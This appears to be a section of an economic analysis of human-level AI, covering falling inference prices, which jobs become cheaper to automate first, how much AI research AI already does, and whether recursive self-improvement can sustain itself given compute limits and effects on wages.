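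The prices customers pay may fall more slowly than the price of a fixed capability. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that US businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. If that rate continued, the price would fall about 2.9-fold a year, and a system that cost ten times the human wage would take 2.2 years to match it. However, this is the price per token, not per finished task. Part of the fall also came from customers choosing cheaper models, as the share of usage going to frontier models dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

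A constant rate also gives the wrong date if the price falls more slowly over time, as Roodman found on benchmarks. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 66% a quarter to 32% two years later, as it did there, a system that starts at ten times the human wage matches that wage after about 0.6 years, and one that starts at a hundred times matches it after about 1.4. A constant decline at the average rate of 13-fold a year gives 0.9 and 1.8 years. The two methods give the same date at a starting ratio of about 1,000, and above that the constant rate gives too early a date. The shorter waits apply only if the price of real work falls as quickly as the price of a benchmark score.

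### Where an expensive system pays first

There is no single wage for the price to match. Using the pay figures from the earlier comparison, the system that starts at $665 an hour becomes competitive with different people at different times:

| Person the AI would replace | Hourly cost | Months until the price matches |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | $143.61 | 11 |
| Median US software engineer | $66.50 | 17 |
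| Median US writer | $35 | 22 |
| Freelancer in the Remote Labor Index | $23 | 25 |

At the fivefold rate, halving the wage delays the match by about five months. A specialist who bills $665 an hour would have no price advantage over the system, even at the start. The table assumes that the system can do all four jobs and needs the same compute for an hour of each, which is unlikely. The system's work in a well-paid job may also need more checking, which would delay the match.

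An early chip shortage matters less while the system is worth its price only for the best-paid work, because relatively few people earn as much as the Google engineer. The chips can run 34,000 AI workers at arrival and about 340,000 after 11 months. As the price falls, more jobs become worth automating, and demand can grow faster than the chips' capacity. Employers of writers may then have to wait longer than 22 months, because they must bid for the same chips against employers of engineers, who can pay more.

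## How fast large effects follow arrival

The developer of a human-level system can sell the work of the first copies to employers, or use those copies itself to help build the next system. The economy would change at very different speeds in the two cases.

### Four expectations

Amodei expects AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes his prediction that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. In this view, a developer trains a system that can do AI research, runs millions of copies on the chips that trained it, uses their discoveries to train a better system, and repeats.

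In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who published an early formal model of AI takeoff that year, guessed that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He also guessed that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI could do all AI research. If chips kept improving at the old rate, overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast. He warned that diminishing returns might prevent this speedup.

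Ord expects a slower start, because few employers will use a system that costs more than a person. That would leave time to study the system and show it to governments. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replies that the price of a given capability falls too quickly for this to last.

A fourth view is that AI companies will keep the scarce compute for their own research, where an hour of good work is worth the most to them. AI progress would then speed up before most jobs change.

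### Who would pay for an expensive system

Ord and Denain mainly disagree about how long human-level AI would stay more expensive than human workers. If prices fell fivefold a year, a system that started at ten to a hundred times the human wage would take 1.4 to 2.9 years to fall to that wage. Denain, replying for Epoch AI, points out that Ord's study of agent costs included only models that were the best available at release, so it couldn't measure later price drops. A year or two is useful to safety researchers but short for a government. Many duties under Illinois's 2026 AI law, for instance, start only in 2028.

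The developer has less reason to wait. Running 1,000 copies around the clock at $665 an hour would cost about $5.8 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Because they never stop, the copies would do the work of about 4,200 full-time researchers, at about $1.4 million each per year. That is a lot for an ordinary researcher, but a better idea can make every experiment more productive. If a company spends $20 billion a year on experiments, making them 10% more productive is worth about $2 billion a year.

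An expensive system could therefore affect AI research while Ord's delay still applied everywhere else. But a few thousand researchers are far fewer than the millions in the first view.

### How much AI research AI already does

In 2026, AI companies published their first detailed measurements of how much AI speeds up their own work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure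 was somewhat lower.

Claude has also run research projects. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. At the Google engineer's $143.61 an hour, the researchers' 80 hours would cost about $11,500, so the agents cost more and closed about four times as much of the gap. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

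Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

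In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. If the tasks it led had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, staff would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would increase that speedup.

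In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Dean forecast that the leading company would have about a million much faster copies at the end of 2027.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also put the work its researchers hand to agents at 3.1 workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace.

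Both companies were measuring their own products. The figures are good evidence that AI now does a lot of research work, but weaker evidence that AI is improving faster because of it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate that effect. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. That acceleration would require each improvement in AI to produce more than enough extra research for another improvement of the same size. They measured AI ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

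The calculation follows a 1% increase in research effort around the loop:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort also roughly tripled. A 1% increase in effort should therefore eventually make algorithms about 1% more efficient.
2. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. To sustain itself, the loop has to turn those 0.065 points into at least another 1% of research effort. That requires about 15% more effort per point.

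Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9% to productivity. That is below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, but the loop still amplifies other progress. At 9%, each 1% of extra effort produces roughly another 0.6%, which produces a little more, for a total of between 2% and 2.5%.

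Changing a single input can reverse the conclusion:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 15% | 9% |
| Twofold productivity | 15% | 4% |
| 1.4-fold productivity | 15% | 2% |
| Fourfold productivity, algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |

The lower productivity figures are the range from a METR survey of technical workers. The tenfold rate is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of model development, not just pre-training. Combining this rate with the older growth rate for research effort may make the last row too favourable to a self-sustaining loop, because AI companies have since greatly increased the compute they spend on running agents.

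The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the latest models doubled research effort over five points, they would meet the threshold of 15% per point. A company could check this by measuring how much more its researchers accomplish with each new model.

In a July research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. IFP, a think tank in Washington, similarly found good evidence of progress towards automating AI research but much less understanding of how much that automation would speed up AI development.

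A company's budget can also be used to estimate the gain per point. If a company divides its research money sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much its progress depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by the value of one index point. They estimate that value at roughly 15% to 30% more copies, using Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate between training and inference. At the high end of that range, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough.

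No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less, but outsiders don't know what it reached.

### Compute for experiments

Inference Magazine argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times more compute would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster. In a common economic formula, this implies exponents of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for researchers. Ten times as many researchers would then double the speed of progress, and a thousand times as many would increase it eightfold.

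Even this may be too optimistic. If every idea needs its own experiment, extra researchers add nothing once the company has no compute left to test their ideas. AI researchers also use chips that could have run those experiments. Inference Magazine concludes that a company shouldn't run any AI researchers whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people.

That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can make an experiment cheaper without having a better idea, for instance by speeding up the training code. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

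But that test leaves a lot of room for improvement, and real training code may not. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, whose code contributors had already made about 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. People needed about $2,500 worth of time for each further 1% improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it quickly picks those apples, and people still have to pick the rest.

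The same can happen across a whole training process. Suppose two parts each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that part 100 times as efficient would cut total compute by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because of the part that AI can't improve.

Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. If the largest run stops growing, AI researchers could keep finding better methods that nobody has enough chips to use. But researchers may have found mostly methods that need large runs because runs were growing, and if growth stopped, they might find methods that work in runs of the existing size.

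Two economists tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiment compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. For now, a shortage of compute seems likely to greatly limit what a million AI researchers could do, but nobody has shown that it would stop the loop of AI improving AI.

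Revenue from selling AI work can ease the shortage by paying for more chips. Ord's expensive first system would slow this process, since it would bring in little revenue from ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues leave this wider loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

### Limits that cheap inference does not remove

Faster AI research might not produce systems that are better at most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at other work. An AI developer could then see rapid progress on its own code while the price of a competent legal memo hardly changed.

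Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If writing the code takes 80% of the time spent on a change and review takes 20%, the change would still take a fifth as long if writing became instant, however cheap the model was. Anthropic now also has Claude review every change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

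More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, either. Anthropic cites figures showing that developers made about a billion code changes in all of 2025 on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The two sources measure different things, and many of the firms may barely use AI, but the survey doesn't suggest that the extra code has yet changed much for a typical business.

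Physical work and waiting also limit how fast large effects follow. A model can propose a drug in an afternoon, but learning what the drug does to patients over decades takes decades of use. Inference Magazine expects automated research in robotics and biology to be limited too, by the number of experiments that laboratories can run. Even office jobs include things that a model can't supply. A doctor reassures patients as well as diagnosing them, and somebody has to be legally responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

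Firms also take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, and only about 20 million personal computers were sold in 1990. AI may spread faster because firms can buy it over the internet, without wiring a factory. But a firm still has to settle which decisions an agent may make, who checks them and what happens to the people who used to make them.

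These limits make it unlikely that the whole economy will change as quickly as AI research might. In early 2025, Inference Magazine estimated that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to yearly economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, say a much larger boost is possible if self-improving AI spreads through the economy.

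### Wages when compute sets the price of work

When AI can do only part of a job, it can raise the value of the rest. Cheap weaving, for example, made printing patterns on cotton more valuable. If an adviser spends six hours a day writing reports and two talking to clients, a model that writes the reports leaves time for four times as many clients. The adviser's income rises if enough people want advice, but may fall otherwise.

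Once AI can do the whole job as well as a person, the cost of running it limits the wage:

highest wage = chips per worker × rent per chip-hour + cost of checking the AI's work

An AI worker that needs the peak speed of one H100 costs about $10 an hour when chips rent for $3 an hour. If nobody needs to check its work, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that to do the same job. If compute per task then falls fivefold while the rent stays the same, the most an employer has reason to pay drops to $2 an hour.

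The rent may change, though. Chip owners charge what the highest bidders will pay, so heavy demand from AI research would raise the cost of replacing workers in other fields. At $20 per chip-hour, the same AI worker costs about $66.50 an hour, as much as the median US software engineer. A chip shortage therefore protects wages in jobs that AI can already do, until the supply of chips grows a lot. Better software can lower wages even during a shortage, because each AI worker then needs fewer chips.

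In economic models of full automation, the wage for any job AI can do moves towards the cost of the compute that replaces the worker. That wage could be less than people need to live on, or more than they earn today if chips are scarce enough. Total income could grow quickly in either case, but most of it would go to the owners of chips and of anything else still scarce, such as land.

People could still earn more for work that customers want a human to do, or that robots do badly. As AI makes other things cheaper, such work can take up a larger share of spending. Farming, by comparison, shrank from 90% of the US economy to less than 1% after machines made food cheap. Amodei thinks the economy might keep making sense in its present form for a while after the "country of geniuses" arrives, but not once AI becomes cheap and effective at almost everything.
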